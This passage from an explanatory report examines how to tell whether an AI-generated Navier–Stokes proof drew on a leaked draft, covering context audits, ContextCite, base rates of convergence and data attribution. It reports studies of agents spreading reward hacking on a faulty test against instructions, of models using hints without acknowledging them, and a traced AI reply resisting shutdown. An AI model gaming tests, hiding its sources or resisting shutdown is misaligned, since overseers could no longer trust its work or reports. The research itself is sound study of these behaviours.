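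OpenAI says it assigned all four versions at the start, which makes this kind of steering less likely in the first prompts. The later prompts need closer checking, because by then the company was choosing which ideas to pass on. The investigator should ask for every version of each prompt, with the name of whoever wrote or edited it.

Some AI products have a memory feature that saves notes from a user's conversations and adds them to later ones. A mathematician who suspects a leak might open a new chat and ask the model to solve the problem, to see whether it produces the disputed method. If memory is on, the model may get the method from notes on the mathematician's own earlier chats. A new account with no memory or connected files provides a better test.

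Software repositories cause a similar problem because they keep old versions of files. If someone deletes a Lean file containing a key lemma, an agent with access to the repository can still read it in the history. NIST warns about tests built from past bugs in real software, since an agent with internet access can look up the developers' fixes. It adds that agents can also find solutions offline. An audit should cover everything the agent could open, including deleted files that remain in the history.

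### Messages between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how readily agents in a group pick up reward hacking from each other. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test, and agents could report the fault instead.

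When agents worked alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams, each agent could read the code its teammates had submitted and see whether the system had accepted it. When this record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The models' weights were fixed, so the difference came entirely from the context.

In one of the experiments, the agents that cheated all wrote their own code. They copied the method but not the wording, so a text search for copied passages would have missed the cheating.

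Labeling the cheat as rejected reduced copying but did not stop it. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one. Telling agents to ignore a leaked page they have already read may not stop them from using it.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors. In networks where the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

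Cheating carried over to new tasks much more often within a conversation than through notes. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on the next, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, it cheated 39% of the time. Summaries may therefore filter out some influences, but a good research summary would keep a proof idea.

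Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks. The agents had a strong reason to copy because honest code always failed. An idea for a proof is harder to understand than a cheat and might spread more slowly, but it could spread quickly if it made progress where other approaches had stalled.

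In the Navier–Stokes logs, it would make sense to work backwards from the finished proof. A specialist would identify the key step, find the earliest message that contains it in any form, and read everything that had entered that agent's context before then. If the agent had tried and discarded several alternatives before the step first appeared, that would suggest it found the step independently. If the step appeared fully formed just after a new prompt or a retrieved page, the specialist would examine that source.

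This search has to include groups other than the one that found the proof, because OpenAI passed ideas between groups in summaries made with Codex. Those summaries are a good place to begin, since they are far fewer than the 2.7 million messages.

### What a rumor tells the people in charge

Even a rumor with no mathematics in it can make an expensive attempt at a problem look more worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gives each of six famous problems a 2% chance of being solvable with current methods. If it then believes a rumor that someone has solved two of them, a problem picked at random from the six has at least a one in three chance of being solvable, by the company's estimate.

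The day after OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao said that even a rumor could set off "a massive amount of AI-powered effort" before the original project had time to reach its full potential (quoted in Willison, 2026). He worried that mathematicians would stop sharing promising directions, breaking with centuries of open science.

The rumor was wrong, at least about Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had not solved the full Navier–Stokes problem, but it still helped prompt an effort that succeeded. A false rumor can influence people as much as a true one if they believe it.

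A rumor can also become more specific as it spreads. OpenAI first describes this one as being about two Millennium Prize problems, but says that by the time it contacted the pair, after finishing its own proof, the rumor had led it to believe they had solved Navier–Stokes.

OpenAI has not said when its staff came to believe this. If they already did when they moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, the rumor may have contributed to that decision, which the company attributes to the Euler proof. If the rumor included names, it would have revealed more, because anyone who heard Buckmaster's name could have guessed that the problem involved fluids.

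Any of this could be missing from the agents' logs, so the investigator would also need staff messages and meeting notes, and should ask each person who wrote prompts what they had heard and when. People's memories of a busy week are unreliable, so messages from the time are better evidence than later interviews.

### Measuring which source made the difference

A log shows what was in the context, but not which parts affected the output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to estimate this by removing parts of the context and seeing what changes. The method is meant to find the sources that caused a statement, which may differ from those that support it. The papers cited in a proof may also differ from those the system relied on to write it.

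The method works as follows:

1. Divide the context into sources, such as sentences or documents.
2. Choose a random subset to keep, with each source equally likely to stay or go.
3. Give the model only that subset and calculate the probability p that it would produce the original statement. The model does not write a new answer.
4. Repeat with other random subsets.
5. Fit a simple formula that predicts the probability from which sources were present. The weight of each source in the formula is its score.

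Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, which makes them awkward to add up. ContextCite therefore converts each one to a logit:

g = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

A probability of 0.5 gives 0, higher ones give positive numbers and lower ones give negative numbers. The formula is then

g ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where v_j is 1 if source j was present and 0 if not, w_j is its score, and b is the baseline with no sources. The fitting method, called LASSO, minimizes the squared prediction errors plus a penalty proportional to the total size of the scores. The penalty pushes most scores to exactly zero. This suits the problem, because a statement usually depends on only a few sources, and it keeps the number of repetitions low. In one example, 32 random subsets were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

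In a hypothetical example, source A is a leaked draft, source B is a published paper and source C is an unrelated news story. The statement is the key step of a proof.

| Sources present | Probability of the statement | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.88 | 2 |
| A and C | 0.73 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.27 | −1 |
| C only | 0.12 | −2 |

Adding A to C raises the logit from −2 to 1, so A scores 3. Adding B to C raises it from −2 to −1, so B scores 1. The first row then gives a baseline of −2 and a score of 0 for C. LASSO's penalty would shrink these scores slightly. The draft mattered most, and the published paper helped a little.

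In tests with two small models, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the context. ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

This method can fail when several sources contain the same information. Suppose two pages both give the key step, and the logit is 2 if either is present and −2 if neither is. Removing only one page changes nothing, so a test that removes sources one at a time would give both a score of 0. Testing random subsets works better, because a quarter of them leave out both pages. Without the penalty, each page would get a score of 2. That score is still misleading, because removing one page has no effect and removing both lowers the logit by 4.

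With ten such pages, only one random subset in 1,024 leaves out all ten. An investigator who tries 32 subsets has about a 3% chance of drawing such a subset. Otherwise every page scores 0, even though the model depended on the information they share. Grouping the sources that contain the same idea and removing them together solves this, but someone has to recognize the idea in each one first.

Long agent runs almost always have this problem. After reading a page, an agent may copy an idea from it into its notes, mention the idea to other agents and use it in several drafts. By the time it writes the final proof, removing the original page makes little difference. An investigator would have to apply ContextCite where the idea first appeared, before the copies existed. ContextCite also measures the probability of a particular wording, so it could give a low score to a page that made the method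 more likely but not that exact wording.

### What the model reports about its sources

Zhou and colleagues found that models often fail to credit a suggestion that changed their answer. An investigator could also read a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before answering. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested how far this reasoning can be trusted by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, as reported in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

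Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, for example with a claim that a Stanford professor favored it or that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the suggested answer. This happened 10,276 times, and the models acknowledged the hint in about 70% of these cases. The rate ranged from 40% to 90% across models.

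DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate was 75% here, compared with 39% in the earlier study. Young suggests that the difference may be due to more explicit hints, a newer version of the model or a looser standard for what counts as an acknowledgment. A second method of classifying the same responses gave an overall rate of 83% instead of 70%. Investigators therefore can't rely on a single figure for how often a model reveals its sources.

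The kind of hint mattered too. Models acknowledged 79% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorized access to the answers, but only 36% of those about their own supposed earlier answer. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned about 95% of harmful hints in logic puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A leaked proof idea would be a helpful hint, so this result suggests that a model may use one without mentioning it.

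A rough keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 88% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, though a short answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a finished proof that mentions no source is poor evidence that the model did not use one, and a company that keeps only the final text discards the more useful record.

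Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute what a missing acknowledgment means. They argue that written reasoning is always a compressed account and may be incomplete without being false. They had three small models answer the same question many times. With the professor's hint, one model had a close to 90% chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 explanations, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in formatting or in data attached to the question.

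Their analysis also suggests that a hint can change the reasoning, and through it the answer, without being mentioned. In a mathematical log, an agent might suddenly favor forcing and give good reasons for it without saying where the idea came from. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions with no planted hints.

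The investigator has to check the retrieval log even if the agent's reasoning mentions no outside source, since the agent may have used a page without naming it. If the reasoning mentions a leaked page, the investigator can look for that page in the log and test whether removing it changes the agent's next step.

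## How much agreement to expect without a leak

Outsiders to a dispute often have little evidence beyond two similar finished results. Whether the similarity suggests a leak depends on the agreement rate, which is how often a system without access to the suspected source reaches the same method. A match is unremarkable if such a system uses the disputed method in nine attempts out of ten, but it needs an explanation if the system does so once in a thousand. Both sides usually have to guess this rate, and a researcher who has spent a year working almost alone on an approach will tend to underestimate it.

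### How often people make the same discovery

Newton and Leibniz independently developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace independently arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such discoveries and inventions. Robert Merton, another sociologist, later studied 264 cases with Elinor Barber. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and the rest had between four and nine. Merton thought that once the necessary knowledge exists, somebody is almost bound to make the discovery.

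The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued in 1979 that chance could produce much the same pattern. Suppose many people try to make each possible discovery, and each has a small chance of success. If an average of μ people succeed, the probability that exactly k do so is

P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) ÷ k!

With μ = 1, nobody makes the discovery 37% of the time, one person does 37% of the time, two do 18% of the time and three do 6% of the time. Of the discoveries that someone makes, 42% have more than one discoverer. The formula predicts three pairs for every triple, compared with 3.5 in Merton's list.

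These lists include only the coincidences that somebody noticed, and some entries count two rather different inventions as the same. Nobody could check every case for a private letter or conversation, so a few of the "independent" discoveries may have involved a leak.

More recent evidence also suggests that researchers often duplicate each other's work. In a 1974 survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, more than 60% of American scientists said someone else had beaten them to a result at least once. In structural biology, teams deposit protein structures in a shared database that keeps them confidential until release. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein later found more than a thousand races in this field in which the second team deposited its structure before the first team's became public, so it could not have copied the released version.

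None of this gives the expected rate of agreement for a particular method, because that rate varies with the problem. Two teams that study the same protein should find the same structure, but two proofs of one theorem can differ at almost every step.

### Similar answers from different models

Language models may agree with one another more often than people do, because developers train them on much of the same text. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered each request 50 times, and the researchers compared the answers' embeddings to measure similarity. In 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity between the model's own answers was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

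Some of the matches were word for word. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

Jiang and colleagues compared these scores with those of answers to unrelated requests, which were between 0.1 and 0.2. That baseline makes 0.8 look higher than it should, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalyzed many of the original answers and looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The original same-request pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some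 convergence remains after accounting for topic and format.

Counting the ideas themselves is more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, a sculptor in 18.4% and a glacier in 2.9%. If a poet suspects a model of copying an unpublished metaphor for time, a matching river is worthless as evidence, because about 80% of answers contain one anyway. A matching glacier gives the poet at least a reason to look further, because only about 3% do.

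Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics the researchers tested, so the rate of agreement on one topic can't be used for another. These results also don't show that models agree more than people do. Comparing time to a river goes back to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and people might choose it just as often. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of them.

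Research ideas show a similar pattern. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, gave 12 leading models the full text of about 100 papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses extending each one. For the materials papers, the average similarity was 0.72 between answers from the same model and 0.64 between answers from different companies' models. The researchers calculated that ten answers from one model amounted to 2.9 distinct hypotheses, and one answer from each of ten models amounted to only 3.6.

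The models had all just read the same paper, which would make anyone's suggestions more alike, and the experiment had no human comparison group. But two AI systems working on the same problem are often in a similar position, because they can read the same literature. Using a different company's model adds less independence than one might expect.

Nobody knows exactly why different models agree. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models share training data or were trained on one another's output, so part of the agreement may come from indirect influence. This matters less in a dispute over one draft, where the question is how often the models would agree without that draft.

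### Shared mistakes

Teachers often catch copying through shared mistakes, since a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Shared mistakes are weaker evidence of copying between language models, which often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Random errors would have matched a third of the time, since each question had three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies.

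Suppose two models give the same wrong answer to each of ten questions. If they chose at random among three wrong options, the probability of this would be (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. With the observed agreement rate of 60%, it is 0.6¹⁰, or about 1 in 165. An investigator who assumed random errors would therefore make the coincidence look about 350 times less likely than the observed rate implies. Even the second figure treats the questions as unrelated, and some wrong options are more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, for example, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

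Some pairs of models agree far more often than usual. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions. They knew of no public statement that the two models were related. The typical rate is 60%, so agreement this close over thousands of questions almost certainly has a specific cause, such as a common base model, although the agreement rate alone isn't enough to identify it.

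A proof can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice question with three wrong options, so a shared mistake in a proof is stronger evidence of a leak than a shared wrong answer. But Lean has checked both main proofs in the Navier–Stokes dispute, so any shared mistakes would have to be in earlier drafts, the explanatory text or the references.

### Ideas that are already in print

Apart from independent discovery or a private leak, a match can result from the system borrowing, without citation, from published work that the unpublished draft also builds on.

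Readers easily miss such borrowing. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si and colleagues (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in language processing to write ideas and to review ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI system wrote them. The reviewers rated the AI system's ideas as more novel than the experts' and slightly less feasible. Gupta and Pruthi included the four public AI proposals from that study in their search for borrowed methods. Two received scores of 4 or 5, which the researchers who wrote the earlier papers confirmed. One of these two proposals followed a published method for measuring a model's uncertainty part by part, but renamed its "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph".

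Software does not reliably find the source either. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers. When a model was given a copy and its source together, it detected the copying about 89% of the time. When the model had to search for the source, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 51% of the time and GPT-4o 69%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected none of the 36 copies they gave it. A disputed step may therefore have a published precedent even if a search finds none.

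The same experiments show how often a model repeats itself. In the original system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic, and about 200 remained after near-duplicates were removed. Gupta and Pruthi generated 500 per topic and had 138 left. Eight times as many attempts produced less than one and a half times as many distinct ideas. A researcher whose idea is one the model keeps repeating should expect a match eventually.

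The experts did not search human-written proposals with the same suspicion, so it is unclear how often people borrow in this way. The researchers who wrote the earlier papers also lowered four of the experts' scores by two points or more. The 24% rate of confirmed borrowing therefore can't show that AI systems borrow more often than people do.

Mathematics provides a separate check. AI systems have been working through the hundreds of open problems left by Paul Erdős, and some turned out to have been solved already. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), problem 397 was the same as a question from a 2012 Chinese team-selection test. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports figures from a public register of AI work on these problems. Of 81 entries with no significant human help, 57 had no known comparable earlier work, and 24 had earlier work that was found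 only afterwards. So about 30% of these results looked new but had a published precedent.

The true share could be higher, since searchers may have missed some precedents. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a search by a forum user with a strong record of finding earlier solutions to problems that AI had apparently solved first. The user found none for this problem, but the paper notes that nobody can prove none exists. Even where a precedent exists, the system may not have used it, because a model can rediscover a published proof.

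### The forced route to Navier–Stokes

Buckmaster's argument assumes that independent efforts would rarely reach the same method, because he knew of almost nobody else who was trying to prove blowup with a smooth force. He may well be right about mathematicians. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, most work on blowup after a 2013 result on fluid in a cylinder relied on computer simulations, with proofs that bounded the simulations' errors. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa worked without computers, which made them outsiders in the field.

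However, the agents that OpenAI assigned to version C had a nearly 100% chance of using a force, because the assignment included one. The route's popularity among mathematicians therefore doesn't measure the agreement rate for OpenAI's agents.

Trying to make the force smooth is not distinctive either. The equation can be rearranged as

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* points out that any flow of constant density satisfies the equation if one defines the force as whatever balances the equation's other terms. A mathematician can therefore choose a flow that blows up and calculate the force it needs. The hard part is choosing a flow whose force stays smooth, as version C requires.

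A match on how the two sides made the force smooth would be much more informative, though this too had a public starting point. Quanta Magazine describes how Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa combine infinitely many "layers", each a well-behaved solution, into a single solution that blows up. Martínez-Zoroa introduced these techniques in his 2021 dissertation, and by 2023 the two mathematicians had constructed a blowup for a version of the Euler equations. Each layer had a smooth force, but the combined force was rough.

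Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on this work, but neither mathematician appears among the 16 references in the version of the proof that OpenAI released on September 8. The references do include other work with forces, such as a 2022 paper by Albritton, Brué and Colombo that used a rough force to get two different solutions from the same starting state. They also include a 2019 paper by Buckmaster and Vlad Vicol.

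OpenAI's construction begins with a vortex that spirals inward and becomes thinner as it speeds up. The force required around its edge would grow without limit. The proof adds small oscillating pulses there, on finer and finer scales, and their motion cancels the part of the force that would become infinite. Both this construction and a cascade of layers involve ever finer scales, but they are not obviously the same.

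If specialists conclude that the pulses are a version of the layers, the missing citation would suggest borrowing from published work, which could explain the similarity without Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts. If the two methods are really different, the agreement with the pair may be limited to using a smooth force. As in Thom's case, a shared step that no published paper contains would be a stronger sign of a leak.

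There is also a selection effect, because people compare only the attempts that worked. Let a_m be the share of attempts that take route m and s_m the chance that such an attempt succeeds. The share of successful proofs that use route m is then

(a_m × s_m) ÷ (sum of a_i × s_i over all routes i)

A route can be very rare among attempts at a problem and still be the one that nearly every successful attempt uses. Suppose only 2% of attempts take the forced route and half of those succeed, while the other 98% succeed one time in a thousand. About 91% of the successful proofs would then use the forced route. OpenAI encouraged its groups to try different approaches and then concentrated on what worked, so even an unpopular route had a good chance of becoming the final method.

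This weakens Buckmaster's point but doesn't refute it. The selection effect explains why a successful proof would use a force, but a hint could still have shortened the search. The explanation also assumes that the other routes are much harder, which nobody has measured.

### Which similarities are telling

A similarity is good evidence of a leak if a system without access to the source would rarely produce it. Similarities that the mathematics requires are therefore poor evidence, even when they look striking. In OpenAI's proof, the radius of the vortex shrinks in proportion to the square root of the time left before the blowup. Another proof could easily share this rate because it is the natural one for a process in which viscosity matters. The vortex's slight lopsidedness seems a stranger choice, but anyone who got that far with the same design would need some such fix, because with perfect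 symmetry the flow would not strengthen the pulses enough near the middle.

Arbitrary choices, like the letter labels that matched Schwartz's earlier paper, are better evidence of a leak. OpenAI's proof calls the outermost part of the flow the "heat exterior", uses the letters E and U for two velocity profiles, and requires a certain exponent to be less than 1/100. Another mathematician could have chosen a different name, different letters and probably a different limit. No one has reported that the pair's drafts contain any of these. If the drafts contained all three, the mathematics alone would hardly explain the match, although 1/100 is such a common round number that sharing only that would mean little.

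Shared unnecessary work can be even stronger evidence of a leak. An author might prove a lemma in every dimension when the argument needs only three, or introduce a quantity that the proof never uses again. A second author working independently has no reason to do the same. Editing may have removed such work from the published papers, so the agents' early messages and the early drafts are better places to look.

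When both sides use AI, an investigator needs to estimate how often even odd notation would match without a leak. Buckmaster and Alpöge used OpenAI's models on their papers, and those models may tend to use the same terms and notation as the one that produced the Navier–Stokes proof. The investigator could ask the models to write up unrelated proofs in the same field and count how often the disputed term or letter appears.

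A specialist should list the draft's most distinctive features before reading the other proof, then report which ones match and which don't. Otherwise, they may pick out accidental matches from the hundreds of features in two long proofs. If someone compares 50 unrelated features, each with a 5% chance of matching by accident, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

| Similarity | Value as evidence | Reason |
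|---|---|---|
| Same problem or official version | Very low | The problem statement is public |
| Standard tool of the field | Very low | Both sides know it from the literature |
| Only workable route | Low | Every successful attempt has to take it |
| Unusual route with a public precedent | Low to moderate | Both sides may have read the same papers |
| Same mistake | Moderate to high | Depends on how tempting the mistake is |
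| Several matching arbitrary choices | High | Independent authors would probably choose differently |
| Same needless detour | High | The argument gives no reason to take it |

### Estimating the rate

The most direct way to estimate an agreement rate is to run a system that could not have had the draft. An investigator would:

1. Define the disputed method precisely enough that two specialists would classify the same attempt in the same way.
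2. Take a version of the model frozen before the draft existed, with a copy of the web from before that date.
3. Give it the original prompt and tools in many separate runs.
4. Have specialists classify the attempts without telling them which answer would help which side.

If k of n runs take the disputed route, the estimated rate is r = k/n. Suppose 60 of 200 runs do. Then r is 30%, and an approximate 95% interval is

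r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) ÷ n) = 0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.30 ± 0.06

or about 24 to 36%. Nearly one run in three would match the draft without any leak, so a match would be weak evidence.

If none of the 200 runs takes the route, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which is plainly wrong. Instead, the investigator can ask how high the rate could be and still leave a 5% chance of seeing no matches:

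(1 − r)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so r ≈ 1.5%

A quick approximation is 3/n. To bring the upper bound down to 0.1%, the investigator would need about 3,000 runs without a match.

The runs have to be independent. A hundred agents that exchange messages count as one run, because one agent's idea can spread to all the others. The runs also have to use the original prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their prompts to ask for less predictable metaphors, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. An instruction to explore different approaches, like the one OpenAI gave its agents, could make them less likely to take an obvious route and more likely to take an unusual one.

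Choosing the frozen model is harder. A version from before August 15 could not have learned from the finished Euler proof, but it could have learned from earlier drafts. To rule out any influence on the general direction, the investigator would need a model from before the project began. Such a model would be much weaker than the one OpenAI used and might never solve the problem. The investigator could count how often the model tries each route first, but that leaves out the selection effect among successful attempts.

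Cost is another reason to test only the early choices. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. Repeating the full run 200 times could cost around a billion dollars, while generating 200 opening plans would cost very little.

If an old model with no access to the drafts often chooses the disputed route, there is little reason to think a newer, more capable one needed a leak to do so. If the old model never chooses it, the result is less convincing, because the newer one may have had help or may simply be better at mathematics. Comparing the newer model with others of similar ability, from companies that never held the drafts, would help to separate these explanations.

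Even if an accidental match is unlikely for any one draft, many can occur across a whole field. Suppose 500 research groups each have an unpublished approach to some problem that an AI company then solves, and each has a 1% chance of an accidental match. On average, five groups would see their own method in the company's announcement and have good reason to suspect a leak, even though none of their work had leaked.

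## Tracing an output to training examples

A company that holds a model's weights and training data can estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output, which researchers call data attribution. Attribution aims to show whether a text affected the output, whereas a membership test can show at most that the text was in the training data. Attribution methods have improved a great deal since 2023, but they still seldom prove that a particular document influenced a particular result.

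### The influence function

Retraining the model without each example in turn would take one training run per example, so researchers estimate the result from the finished model instead. The best-known estimate, the influence function, comes from the statistics of the 1970s:

influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, q is the output, and L is the model's loss. The formula has three parts:

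- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the training example's loss. It lists, for every weight in the model, how much the loss on z would change if that weight rose slightly, and so gives the direction in which z pulls the weights.
- H is the Hessian, which describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse turns the pull into a movement. The weights move little in directions where the rest of the data holds them firmly in place, and further where it does not.
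- ∇L(q) is the gradient of the output's loss, which converts that movement into a change in how well the model predicts q.

Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives the estimated rise in the loss on q if z were removed. A positive influence means z made the output more likely.

Take a model with a single weight θ that always predicts the number θ, with a loss of (θ − y)² on a number y. Its training data is 100 numbers with an average of 3, so training sets θ to 3. One of the 100 numbers is a 6, and the output in question is a 4. The gradient for the 6 is 2 × (3 − 6) = −6, the Hessian is 2, and the gradient for the 4 is 2 × (3 − 4) = −2. Therefore

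influence = (−2) × ½ × (−6) = 6

Dividing by 100 gives a predicted rise in loss of 0.06. This is close to the actual rise, since retraining without the 6 would set θ to about 2.97 and raise the loss on the 4 from 1 to 1.0615. A training number of 1 has an influence of −4 because it pulls the model away from the 4, while a 3 has no influence because the model already predicts it perfectly.

The formula assumes that removing one example changes the model only slightly. If the training data were just four numbers, still with an average of 3, the predicted rise from removing the 6 would be 1.5 and the true rise would be 3.

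### Approximations for large models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the formula to Anthropic research models with up to 52 billion weights. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for the largest model it would have more than 10²¹ entries. The researchers used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and describes each one with much smaller matrices. They also left out some kinds of layers.

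The formula also assumes training stopped at the lowest possible loss, which never happens with large models. Away from that point, the Hessian may have no usable inverse. Grosse and colleagues made the calculation possible by replacing the Hessian with a related matrix and adding a small constant to the curvature. The score instead estimates how the finished model would shift if someone trained it a little more on z while keeping its weights and predictions close to what they were. It can miss an example that mattered because it set off a large reorganization early in training.

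Calculating a gradient for every training text would take as much computation as pretraining the model, and a simple search would repeat that work for every output. One shortcut is to select 10,000 candidate texts by keyword, which favors texts that share words with the output. Another is to calculate each text's gradient once and use it for dozens of outputs. Grosse and colleagues used the second method to scan at least 10 million passages per output. That was only a fraction of the training data, and a disputed draft outside the sample would get no score.

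### From shared phrases to shared themes

One output that Grosse and colleagues traced was an AI assistant's reply that it did not want to be shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were about colonial bishops and Israeli politics. In the 52-billion-weight model, the most influential passages included a science fiction scene with the spaceship computer Hal and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. The larger model had apparently drawn on texts with a similar theme but very different wording.

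This pattern held for programming, mathematics and role-playing too, so the texts that most influence a large model's output may look nothing like it. One odd exception was that a text had almost no influence if its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the output. For a translation from English to Chinese, a passage of English sentences, each followed by its Chinese translation, had an influence of 0.116, compared with 0.030 when the Chinese came first. The researchers caution that this may be a limitation of influence functions, since a model could learn to connect the two orders in ways that the formula doesn't capture.

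### Facts and procedures

Influence also works differently for facts and for reasoning. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions.

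For the factual questions, the 500 most influential documents included the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, which had harder questions. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Some of the missing answers were in the 5 million documents but ranked lower. The high-ranking documents often showed the method instead of the answer. For questions asking for the slope of a line through two points, documents with a formula or code for slopes ranked in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others, and each document had less influence than it did for factual questions.

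A proof is a piece of reasoning, but its sources may not be spread over many papers that demonstrate similar techniques. The study used school-level exercises, for which the training data contains many examples. An unusual step that appears in only one research group's drafts may behave more like a rare fact, with a few documents contributing most of the influence. The 5 million documents were also only a sample of the training data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the sample could have missed the most influential documents for reasoning if those are very rare, though they think this unlikely. They describe their results as evidence rather than proof.

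### Matching the wording with OLMoTrace

Text tracing searches the training data for passages from the output, without using gradients. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the open Olmo models, whose full training data is public. It searches the data from every stage of training, which comes to 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents.

OLMoTrace looks for the longest runs of tokens in a response that also occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the runs made of the least common tokens, about one for every 20 tokens of the response, because these are the least likely to match by chance. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each run and ranks them by how many keywords they share with the user's prompt and the model's response. The search is fast because the developers sorted every position in the data alphabetically in advance, by the text that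 starts there, so each lookup is like finding a word in a dictionary. Tracing an average response of 458 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

In one example, an Olmo model solving a competition problem calculated that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. OLMoTrace found the same line of calculation in the post-training data. That line is the textbook formula with the numbers filled in, and a model that had never trained on the document could easily have written it. OLMoTrace's developers warn against assuming that a matching document caused the output. The search finds a document that resembles the output but does not compare the model with one trained without that document.

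It can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code whose variables the researchers had renamed. It did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke up the match, and the true source no longer ranked first. Changing the letters in a proof's equations would have the same effect.

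### Predicting the outcome of retraining

An attribution method is only useful if it predicts what would happen without the example, and researchers can check this on small models. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

1. Make n smaller versions of the training data, each with a different random share of the examples removed, such as 1%.
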